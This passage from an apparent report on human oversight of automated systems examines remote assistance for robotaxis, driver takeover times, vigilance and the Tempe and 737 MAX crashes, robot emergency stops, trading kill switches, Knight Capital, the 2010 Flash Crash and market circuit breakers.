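In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that poor queue management could make this worse by causing delays to spiral. He wrote that he had seen inadequate systems across the industry for ranking requests and assigning them to people. He also noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking each other. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may spend time on a boxed-in car before anyone helps the car in front of it. Smith offered this as speculation and raised two other possibilities: that the blackout had cut the cars' wireless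 connections, or that the cars had rejected the agents' suggestions. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits his queue explanation best.

Koopman, the safety researcher, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. The company paused service that evening, after the jams had formed, and resumed on Sunday afternoon. Koopman asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars could block the roads.

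Waymo emphasised the scale of the outage, which caused gridlock well beyond its own cars, and said its approach had worked in smaller outages. But it also said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. That largely supports Koopman. A check that is harmless with a hundred cars can overwhelm the agents when there are thousands, and the company could have calculated this in advance.

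The deferral rule in the previous section shows what went wrong with the checks. The longer an answer takes, the higher the chance of error must be before asking is worthwhile. For the taxi behind a van, a ten-minute wait would put that threshold above 100%, so it should never ask. A car without information about the length of the queue will keep asking as if the answer would take seconds. At a dark junction, where a wrong move could injure somebody, asking may still be right even if the answer takes ten minutes, but then the company needs enough people to answer.

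Waymo's cars now receive information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also adjusted its driving software, gave its hotline staff more training and introduced triage to deal with the most urgent problems first. Better information reduces the number of requests, and triage changes the order in which they are handled, but neither increases the number of staff. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond, how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or how many remote agents it had for each car.

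Another approach is to limit the number of machines in service. Zoox told Senator Markey's office that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are. If they are stretched, it brings in more staff, moves work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. This comes close to what Koopman recommended. However, it helps more with a gradual rise in requests than with a sudden spike, when most of the cars are already on the road.

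### Staffing ratios elsewhere

Published ratios of people to machines vary widely, partly because the people counted do different jobs. According to a commentary from Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis but have since loosened the rule. The commentary attributes the rule to concerns about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. A ratio set partly to protect jobs is weak evidence of how much help the cars needed.

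Pavement delivery robots have fewer people per machine, and they can usually wait more safely than a car. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reported on a service in Seoul in which one operator supervises more than 20 robots. According to the article's headline, remote staff still steer the robots through every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel.

Rojas took these figures from Lee (2026), *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, which reports an announcement by Woowa Brothers, the company that runs the robots, rather than an independent study. Lee's article does not support the claim about every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel. The 99.2% is a share of the distance travelled, not of journeys as Lee's headline says. On a 2-kilometre trip, the remaining 0.8% is 16 metres, about the width of a large road, so the figure would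 be consistent with a person helping on every trip. It also leaves out the time a robot spends standing still while it waits for an answer, because waiting adds no distance.

The company also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level since the service began in February 2025, while the number of robots per operator has risen from two or three to more than 20. It credits a change in the operators' work. They used to watch every robot continuously, but software now gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. This fits Cummings and Mitchell's finding that unnoticed problems caused the longest waits.

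The thinner staffing does not seem to have slowed deliveries. Between March 2025 and October 2026, the average distance per order rose by 17%, while the time from dispatch to collection by the customer fell by 17%. But the service is small. *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다* (변, 2026), a Korean report of the same announcement, puts the fleet at 20 robots, so one operator evidently covers all of it. Like the single agent in the table, that operator has no colleague to take the next request when two robots need help at the same time.

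Rojas also describes a much larger American operator, Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 robots. It announced in December 2026 that new software had cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50% in difficult, crowded places. The effect on staffing depends on whether the company counts interventions per hour or per mile. If the cut is per hour, an operator who could serve 20 robots can now serve about 29. If it is per mile, a robot that travels 50% faster needs help as often per hour as before, so the operator can serve no more robots in those places.

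### What the companies would not disclose

None of the seven American companies told Senator Markey how often people intervene, though some explained why. Waymo said it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but regards the figures as trade secrets because competitors could use them to judge its engineering progress. May Mobility argued that companies count requests differently, so comparing them could mislead. This is a fair objection to ranking the companies, but a common definition of a request would solve the problem. Senator Markey's office was especially concerned about Tesla because its operators can also drive the cars.

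Without the intervention rate, the number of staff gives only a loose upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Seventy agents on duty day and night, each answering a request every 20 seconds, could handle about 2.1 million requests a week, or up to five for each of the more than 400,000 rides Waymo provides weekly. If each answer took a minute, the limit would fall to fewer than two per ride. The same staff would also be consistent with one request in every 50 rides, if Waymo kept most of its agents idle in case of a surge.

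Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 cars shows that people are not secretly driving the cars, since 70 people could drive at most 70 at once. It can't show how often the cars request help, though Human Progress took it as proof that the software handles the vast majority of driving situations without doing so. To estimate that frequency, or to judge whether a company could cope with another blackout, outsiders would need to know how many requests reach a person, how long each one takes, and how many arrive in the busiest few minutes.

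## Taking over the controls at short notice

The handover, the transfer of continuous control to a person, is the hardest intervention to do quickly, because the person has to control the machine while still working out what is happening. Someone who takes over a car has to steer, brake and watch the traffic continuously until the problem has passed, often after minutes or hours of doing something else. A remote agent who only gives the car guidance can do so in one message.

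### From the request to stable control

A handover in an automated car has six stages:

1. *Request.* The car sounds a tone, shows a message or vibrates the seat.
2. *Eyes back.* The driver looks up at the road.
3. *Hands and feet back.* The driver puts down whatever they were holding and reaches for the wheel and pedals.
4. *Understanding.* The driver checks the traffic, the mirrors and the speed, and works out why the car asked.
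5. *First action.* The driver steers, brakes or switches the automation off.
6. *Stable control.* The driver holds the lane and speed as well as somebody who had been driving all along.

Drivers often take their first action before they fully understand the scene. *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, by the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), describes a simulator experiment with 60 people aged 20 to 76. After a very distracting drive, 90% of them had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands and feet in place within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at the mirror and the speedometer. Many therefore drove manually for several seconds before checking what was behind them or how fast they were going.

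Drivers take even longer to regain good control. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that 37 experienced drivers in a motorway simulator took 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane. At 70 miles per hour, a car covers more than a kilometre in that time.

A driver who takes over can grab the wheel with little thought because the movement is practised, but needs several looks to understand the traffic. One glance shows where the other cars are but not how quickly they are closing in. The driver also has to regain a feel for how sharply the car turns at its current speed, which someone who has been driving all along gets from constant small corrections.

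Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eye movements, arm muscle activity and steering of 15 drivers who had to take over and avoid an obstacle. The drivers hardly steered during the first second, steered too much between about two and six seconds, and then settled. With less notice, they spent less time looking around before they acted, so a fast response can mean that the driver knows less about the scene.

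At first the driver lacks situation awareness. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A driver who looks up may notice a lorry at once, realise a second later that it is braking, and only then expect the car behind it to swing into the next lane. Some researchers now measure situation awareness separately from speed of response. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) combined three traffic densities with three distracting tasks, and used questionnaires and eye movements to assess how well drivers understood each scene.

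### How long drivers take

Most studies report takeover time, the time from a takeover request, or from the first sign of a hazard, to the driver's first action. It leaves out the time the driver then needs to regain stable control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for particular groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one condition.

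| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 seconds longer |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds shorter |

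The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of holding a device is better supported and easier to act on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who might have to take over urgently should not use handheld devices, and that a mounted screen could be safer.

The first row shows that drivers take longer to assume control when they have more time, which they use, for example, to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Takeover time therefore partly measures how hurried drivers feel. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

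Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, suspected that experiments built around emergencies did not represent ordinary handovers well, such as those when leaving a motorway. Their review of 25 earlier studies found an average takeover time of 2.96 seconds, with an average of 6.37 seconds' warning. They then asked 26 drivers to take over in a simulator when nothing urgent was happening. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading a newspaper than when they had been watching the system.

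Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over from the automated car, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At the simulated speed of 70 miles per hour, the car travelled about 800 metres during the slowest response. Eriksson warned that giving drivers only seven seconds, as some emergency studies had, could make them swerve or brake harshly needlessly.

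Drivers took over faster on a real motorway than in a simulator. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) reported a median of 3.08 seconds for 12 people in a Tesla, against 4.56 seconds in the simulator. The longest times were 15.41 and 25.75 seconds respectively. However, drivers in the simulator had to press a button on a central screen, whereas those in the Tesla could brake, steer or push a stalk. Requests to take over also came every 30 to 45 seconds in both settings, so drivers knew another was due soon. A driver who has been reading for an hour may well be slower.

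The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average takeover time doesn't show how slow they are. After reviewing 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) concluded in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that takeover times are typically skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. Suppose the average is 3 seconds, the standard deviation is 2, and the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed shape. In a million handovers, about 44,500 drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 11,000 would need more than 10. If the times instead followed a symmetrical bell curve with the same average and spread, only about 230 drivers would need more than 10 seconds, so a designer who assumed a bell curve would badly underestimate the danger.

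The studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed recommended warning drivers 5 to 15 seconds ahead. On average, the recommended warning was 6 seconds longer than the takeover time, to leave time for the manoeuvre that follows. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need, from signs such as gaze and hand position, and add a margin. However, drivers may mistake very early warnings for false alarms.

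Experimenters still differ widely in how much warning they give drivers. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* gave 5 seconds to drivers who were watching videos or sending messages, and *Highly automated driving* gave 8 seconds to drivers who were reading. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers who had been allowed to sleep in a reclined seat had 30 seconds before the car stopped.

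Cars on sale may give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars drifting out of their lane signalled the driver to take over only about half a second before they left it. Even the fastest group average in the 2019 analysis was longer.

### Ten seconds, then a stop

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour. When the car needs the driver back, it goes through these steps:

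| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| At once | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, closes films and games on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| Within 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds a vibration or a jolt |
| 10 seconds or later | Starts to stop by itself, with hazard lights on, if the driver has not taken over |
| After stopping | Stays put until the driver moves it |

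The car should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second every second. From 130 kilometres per hour, it would travel about 360 metres during the ten seconds of warning and another 160 while braking, stopping about 19 seconds after the request. For an event known in advance, such as reaching its motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough to stop before that point. At this speed, that means at least 520 metres ahead, unless the car slows down sooner.

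The rule does not guarantee ten seconds' warning before every hazard. If a load falls off a lorry, the car must signal the driver to take over as soon as it detects the problem, and must brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. After a severe fault, the car may begin to stop immediately.

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time, and 90% of the German drivers switched off the automation in slightly less than that. Those drivers needed more than ten seconds to check the mirror and speedometer, and Merat's drivers needed far longer to regain stable control. Under this regulation, the car would stop before the slowest driver in Southampton responded. It would stop on the hard shoulder if it can change lanes by itself, and otherwise possibly in a live lane. A stationary car on a motorway is dangerous, but less so than a moving car that nobody is steering.

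The car must also monitor the driver. It must request a takeover if the driver unfastens the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also warn the driver if it has not detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking and head movement, in the last 30 seconds. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car requests a takeover. If each step takes the full time, a driver who has fallen asleep could travel for 55 seconds before the car begins to stop, which is acceptable only because the car is still driving competently.

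When a driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a takeover request, the car also checks that they are looking at the road or the mirrors before it hands over control. This prevents a half-asleep driver from ending the automation just by gripping the wheel, but a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the road understands what is happening there.

### Watching for rare events

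During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on patrol missed submarines late in their watches. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a simple test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial one step a second and occasionally jumped two steps. Each volunteer watched it alone for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. There were twelve double jumps in each half-hour.

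Mackworth reported in 1948 that volunteers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second and 28% in the last. This decline in detection is called the vigilance decrement. Laziness is a poor explanation, because the volunteers knew he was testing them and had nothing else to do. Their performance held up better when they alternated in half-hour turns, or when he told them each time whether they had caught the signal.

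Supervising a car is a harder version of this task. Mackworth's volunteers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average. If a car travels at 60 miles per hour and needs its driver to take over once every 10,000 miles, the driver waits about 167 hours between takeovers. During that time the driver also gets no feedback on their attention, since a car that drives well looks the same whether or not anyone is watching. A more reliable car makes the task harder, as Bainbridge's ironies of automation would predict.

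### The crash in Tempe

Uber's test programme relied on one person to keep watching. In the Tempe crash of March 2018, that person, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down until just before the car hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night.

The software gave only 0.2 seconds' warning, largely because Uber had programmed it to wait one second after detecting an emergency to avoid braking for false alarms. If, after that second, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent a crash, the car sounded an alarm and slowed gently, leaving any harder braking to the driver, who by then had very little time to act.

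Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, to stop the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

The police concluded that Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The police also calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped about 13 metres short of Herzberg. In 2019 the NTSB named Vasquez's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber. The company had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the in-car video of its drivers.

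Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Using a phone at the wheel is a choice, unlike the involuntary decline that Mackworth measured. But long uneventful drives make that choice more tempting, and Uber could have expected some drivers to give in.

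### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In its safety analysis, Boeing similarly assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds, an assumption that regulators' guidance allowed.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's simulator tests triggered only MCAS, but in a real failure the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about speed and height. The NTSB criticised Boeing in 2019 for not testing how pilots would respond to all of these together.

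Two 737 MAX airliners crashed after such failures, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In the first crash, the captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, but it kept reactivating. The airline's pilots did not know the program existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

Boeing then made MCAS compare two sensors, act only once each time the nose rises too high, and never push harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column. Pilots also received new training, but the redesign mainly made it less critical for them to react quickly.

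### Asleep at the wheel

Drivers of cars with assistance systems have the same duty as Vasquez, usually without her training. Under United Nations rules for such systems, the driver remains responsible. Tesla says Autopilot and Full Self-Driving require "fully attentive" drivers.

In September 2026, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government to act on Tesla drivers sleeping at the wheel. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that he cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appeared to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. They don't establish how common this is, since people film only what they find remarkable, and some may be staged. But Tesla had recalled about 2 million cars in 2023 to improve their checks on drivers' attention, and any genuine recent case suggests that those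 checks can still fail.

Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had tested the checks with the cabin camera blocked, or with drivers wearing sunglasses or hats to defeat it. NHTSA was also investigating 3.2 million cars to find out whether Full Self-Driving could fail to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. A sleeping driver can't respond without a warning, so the two faults together would leave nobody in control.

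A car under UN Regulation 157 can handle a driver nodding off for a minute, because the system is responsible for the driving and will stop the car if nobody responds. From the driver's seat, a supervised car may seem to drive just as well, but somebody has to notice its mistakes, including those it doesn't detect.

### Driving from a distance

In remote driving, the person who takes over isn't in the car. They don't know what happened in the last few minutes, see only what the cameras show, and can't feel the car tilt or slide. Network delay also makes steering unstable.

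Suppose a car is a distance *x* from the middle of its lane, and the driver steers it back at a rate proportional to the distance they see. If the driver's correction takes effect τ seconds after what they saw, then

dx/dt = −k·x(t − τ)

where *k* measures how strongly the driver corrects. If k·τ is below about 0.37, the car returns smoothly to the middle. Above that, the driver is still correcting an error that has already gone, so the car overshoots and swings from side to side. Above about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last.

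A driver sitting in the car might have a *k* of 1 and a delay of 0.2 seconds. The product is 0.2, so the steering is smooth. If a network adds half a second, the product rises to 0.7 and the car weaves before it settles. To steer smoothly again, the driver would have to correct about half as strongly. Real drivers do better than this model because they look ahead and anticipate, but the model shows why slowing down helps. The same turn of the wheel moves a slower car sideways less quickly, which lowers *k*.

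Tesla described to Senator Markey's office two speed limits that make both the handover and the steering easier. Its remote staff can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less, which removes most of the time pressure, because they can look around before moving a stationary car. They can then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, which keeps the effect of delay small, since a car at that speed travels about 2.2 metres in half a second.

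Collisions still happen. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a Tesla that had stopped at the end of a dead-end street in Houston. A remote driver steered it onto a grassy slope, where it hit a tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Tesla had reported two earlier incidents involving remote intervention, in July 2025 and January 2026. The speed limits kept the Houston crash minor. At that speed, a car travels less than half a metre during a half-second delay, so a poor view of the ground is a likelier cause than network delay.

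### Can monitoring make handover safe?

Supporters of handover argue that cars can keep drivers ready by watching them and warning them in stages. Merat and colleagues tested a strict version, in which the automation switched itself off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. By the third time, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road. But this also handed control to drivers who weren't paying attention, and their gaze and steering were less steady afterwards than when the handover came at regular intervals. A car that instead slows down or stops when its driver looks away avoids this problem.

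Critics reply that no amount of monitoring makes a passive person reliable at taking over. In about 2013, Google had its own employees supervise cars that drove themselves on motorways. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 miles per hour. The company gave up on handover and set out to build cars that need no driver.

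Drivers can also fail while they appear to be paying attention. In a 2018 study by Trent Victor and colleagues in *Human Factors*, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one of the 76 hit it, although they had seen it coming and a gaze-tracking camera would have classed them as attentive. They had come to expect the car to avoid it.

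That experiment is strong evidence against relying on supervision to prevent a sudden crash, but weaker evidence against a handover in which the car alerts the driver early and can stop by itself. Monitoring and graded warnings are useful in such a handover because they reduce how often the car has to stop in traffic. The critics are right about cases where the driver has only a few seconds to prevent a crash. Even if most drivers respond well, some will be much slower and act too late.

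## Stopping the system and reversing what it did

Stopping a machine takes less skill than taking over its controls, because nobody has to operate it afterwards. A factory worker can press a red button without knowing what is wrong with the robot. But stopping works differently for a robot arm, a trading program and a car in traffic, and it often leaves people with a new problem, such as a suspended load or billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares.

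### How a robot stops

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What the robot does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to its motors at once | The arm may leave its path, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load |
| 1 | Brakes with its motors, then cuts the power | Needs working motors and a working controller |
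| 2 | Brakes with its motors, then holds still under power | A fault could set it moving again |

Most robot arms have brakes that springs close and electricity holds open, so cutting the power clamps the joints. In a category 0 stop, each joint halts at its own rate, and the tool can swing off course. A category 1 stop can keep the arm on its path while it slows down. Category 2 suits short interruptions, such as a worker reaching in to load a part, because the robot can resume as soon as the worker leaves. If the arm moves during the stop, a separate monitor cuts the power.

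A person triggers an emergency stop, which must be category 0 or 1. The button stays down until somebody resets it by hand, and resetting it must not start the robot. A sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when somebody enters the inner zone around the robot. A protective stop can be any category. If the designers have shown that it is safe, the robot may restart by itself once the zone is clear.

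The automatic stop is much quicker. The robot in the earlier example, moving at 1 metre per second, travels 0.25 metres after a sensor detects a person. If a colleague has to notice the danger and press a button, which takes at least a second, it travels at least 1.25 metres. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, therefore treats the button as a backup to other safeguards.

People who program a robot from inside its safety zone hold a three-position switch. The robot moves only while they keep the switch half pressed. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

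Cutting the power can also be dangerous. A drone would fall, and a robot arm that has pinned a worker against a wall would stay there because its brakes lock. The robot safety standard therefore requires a way to move the arm without its motors.

### What a trading kill switch cancels

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires a trading firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the venues where it trades. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This lets it cancel only the orders from a faulty algorithm.

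Under the rule, each firm writes its own policy on who may use the kill switch and when. Compliance staff must at all times have access to the switch or be able to reach somebody who does. A companion standard requires exchanges to have a kill switch too, partly so that they can cancel orders for firms that can no longer cancel their own.

The kill switch leaves existing positions open, because a completed trade is a contract with somebody else. Suppose a program has bought 120,000 shares of the wrong company at $50 each and has an order for another 100 waiting. The switch cancels the order for 100, but the firm still owns $6 million of shares it doesn't want. To sell them it has to send new orders, and a person has to decide how fast. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but the price may also fall while the firm waits.

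Cancelling every order can even add risk. If a firm has just bought shares and its next order would have sold futures to offset them, the kill switch leaves the firm without that protection. Cancelling orders also doesn't prevent a program from sending new ones. Article 14 therefore requires firms to have separate arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and for managing the positions it leaves. Firms must be able to shut it down "without creating disorderly trading conditions" and must test these arrangements every year.

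### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost more than $460 million because a faulty program ran for 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router, the software that split customers' orders into small ones and sent them to exchanges, still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

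In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, ready for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began on 1 August. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg, so the flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

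From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had nearly an hour and a half to investigate before the market opened at 9:30, but the firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions had come from.

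The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Reverting a bad update is often sensible, but it made these servers malfunction as well, because the previous version contained Power Peg and incoming orders still carried the flag.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion that it didn't own. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. An earlier stop would have saved only roughly that much per minute, since the loss also depended on the prices at which Knight closed the positions. But if it had disconnected the router after five minutes, even without understanding the fault, it would probably have avoided most of the loss.

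The SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to any control that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block at that limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule and merged with a rival in 2013.

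Dave Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, took Knight's failure as an argument for automation. In WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?* he said that people can't monitor such complex systems and that computers should do it. Knight's case supports his view on detecting the fault, but a simple rule telling staff to disconnect the system before diagnosing the problem would also have helped a great deal.

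### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 2010, an automatic pause came just before prices recovered. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual orders with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

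Trading volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them with one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holding by only about 200. At 9% of volume, those trades alone would have led the fund's program to sell about 2,400 more.

By then, the total value of offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of its morning level. Duffy (2010), then executive chairman of the exchange's owner, CME Group, told a Senate committee that the futures price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic safeguard, which paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) explained that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange completed no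 trades. When trading resumed, the price rose by nearly 4% in three minutes, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is crashing, so the new offers probably came mainly from programs and from traders who were already watching. Many individual shares, which the pause did not cover, kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, which suggests that the pause helped. But this is a rough comparison from a single event, and buyers might have returned anyway.

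### Cancelling trades afterwards

Share prices had mostly returned to sensible levels by 3 p.m., but in the preceding 20 minutes more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, because the only orders left were placeholders that market makers had posted far from the real price to meet their duty to quote prices. That evening the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all of these trades.

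Any cut-off would have been arbitrary. Somebody who sold a $50 share for $19 got it back, while somebody who sold one for $21 did not. Exchange officials worked out this common standard only as the markets closed, the SEC reported, so traders could not have known it during the crash.

This uncertainty also gave firms a reason to stay out of the market just when buyers were most needed. Firms deciding whether to resume trading worried that exchanges might later cancel one side of a pair of trades. For example, if a firm bought a share at $10 and sold it at $30, and the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would owe a share it no longer had.

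American exchanges later adopted clearer thresholds. After Knight's error, they cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, and Knight had to bear its losses on the rest. A late reversal can also take money from people who traded in good faith. Two firms that lost profits when the London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades in 2022 took the exchange to court, but English judges ruled against them in 2023 and 2024.

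### Today's circuit breakers

American share markets now have two kinds of circuit breaker, one for single shares and one for the whole market. For single shares, a scheme called Limit Up–Limit Down sets a price band around the average price of the previous five minutes, and exchanges don't allow trades outside it. If the market for a share stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

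The band works at machine speed. If a mistaken order would push a large company's share price down 30% in a tenth of a second, the band stops the fall at about 5% without anybody noticing. The pause works at human speed, and people become involved only if the problem lasts. The band does not catch the smaller crashes of around 1% that Johnson and colleagues counted.

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. JD Supra sets out the three levels. The last row of the table comes from CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* and applies to S&P 500 futures outside American trading hours.

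| What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|
| A large company's share, priced above $3, is stuck 5% from its recent average | That share pauses for 5 minutes |
| Most other shares above $3 are stuck 10% from their recent average | That share pauses for 5 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 7% | All shares pause for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 13% | All shares pause for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |
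| S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5% within an hour overnight | Those futures pause for 2 minutes |

The bands are wider for cheaper shares and, for many shares, near the close. The halts at 7% and 13% apply only before 3:25 p.m. Exchanges generally halt share-index futures at the same time as the shares, according to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020). Otherwise sellers could move to the market that was still open, much as the crash of 2010 spread from futures to shares.

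The length of a pause determines what people can do during it. After their systems paused in 2010, firms had to find out whether the price data were wrong, how much they had gained or lost, whether they were near their risk limits and whether their computers could handle the volume. People can do none of this in five seconds. A trader can check the data and the news and correct an order in five minutes, and a firm can consult senior managers and arrange more cash in fifteen.

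A circuit breaker also needs accurate data. On the morning of 24 August 2015, many shares had not yet opened, so the S&P 500 calculation used their closing prices from the previous trading day. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces findings by SEC staff, reports that this probably made the index's fall look smaller. The index never registered a 7% fall, so the market-wide halt did not trigger. Meanwhile, the single-share rule paused trading nearly 1,300 times, often in funds whose underlying shares were still trading. These pauses made the funds harder to price.

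### Do halts make traders rush?

Critics of circuit breakers argue that the prospect of a halt can cause the very fall the halt is meant to interrupt, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading halts when the market is down 7%. The market is down 6%, and a fund has to raise cash today. If it waits, a halt may prevent it from selling in time, so it sells now. Other funds reason the same way, and their combined sales push the market to the threshold.

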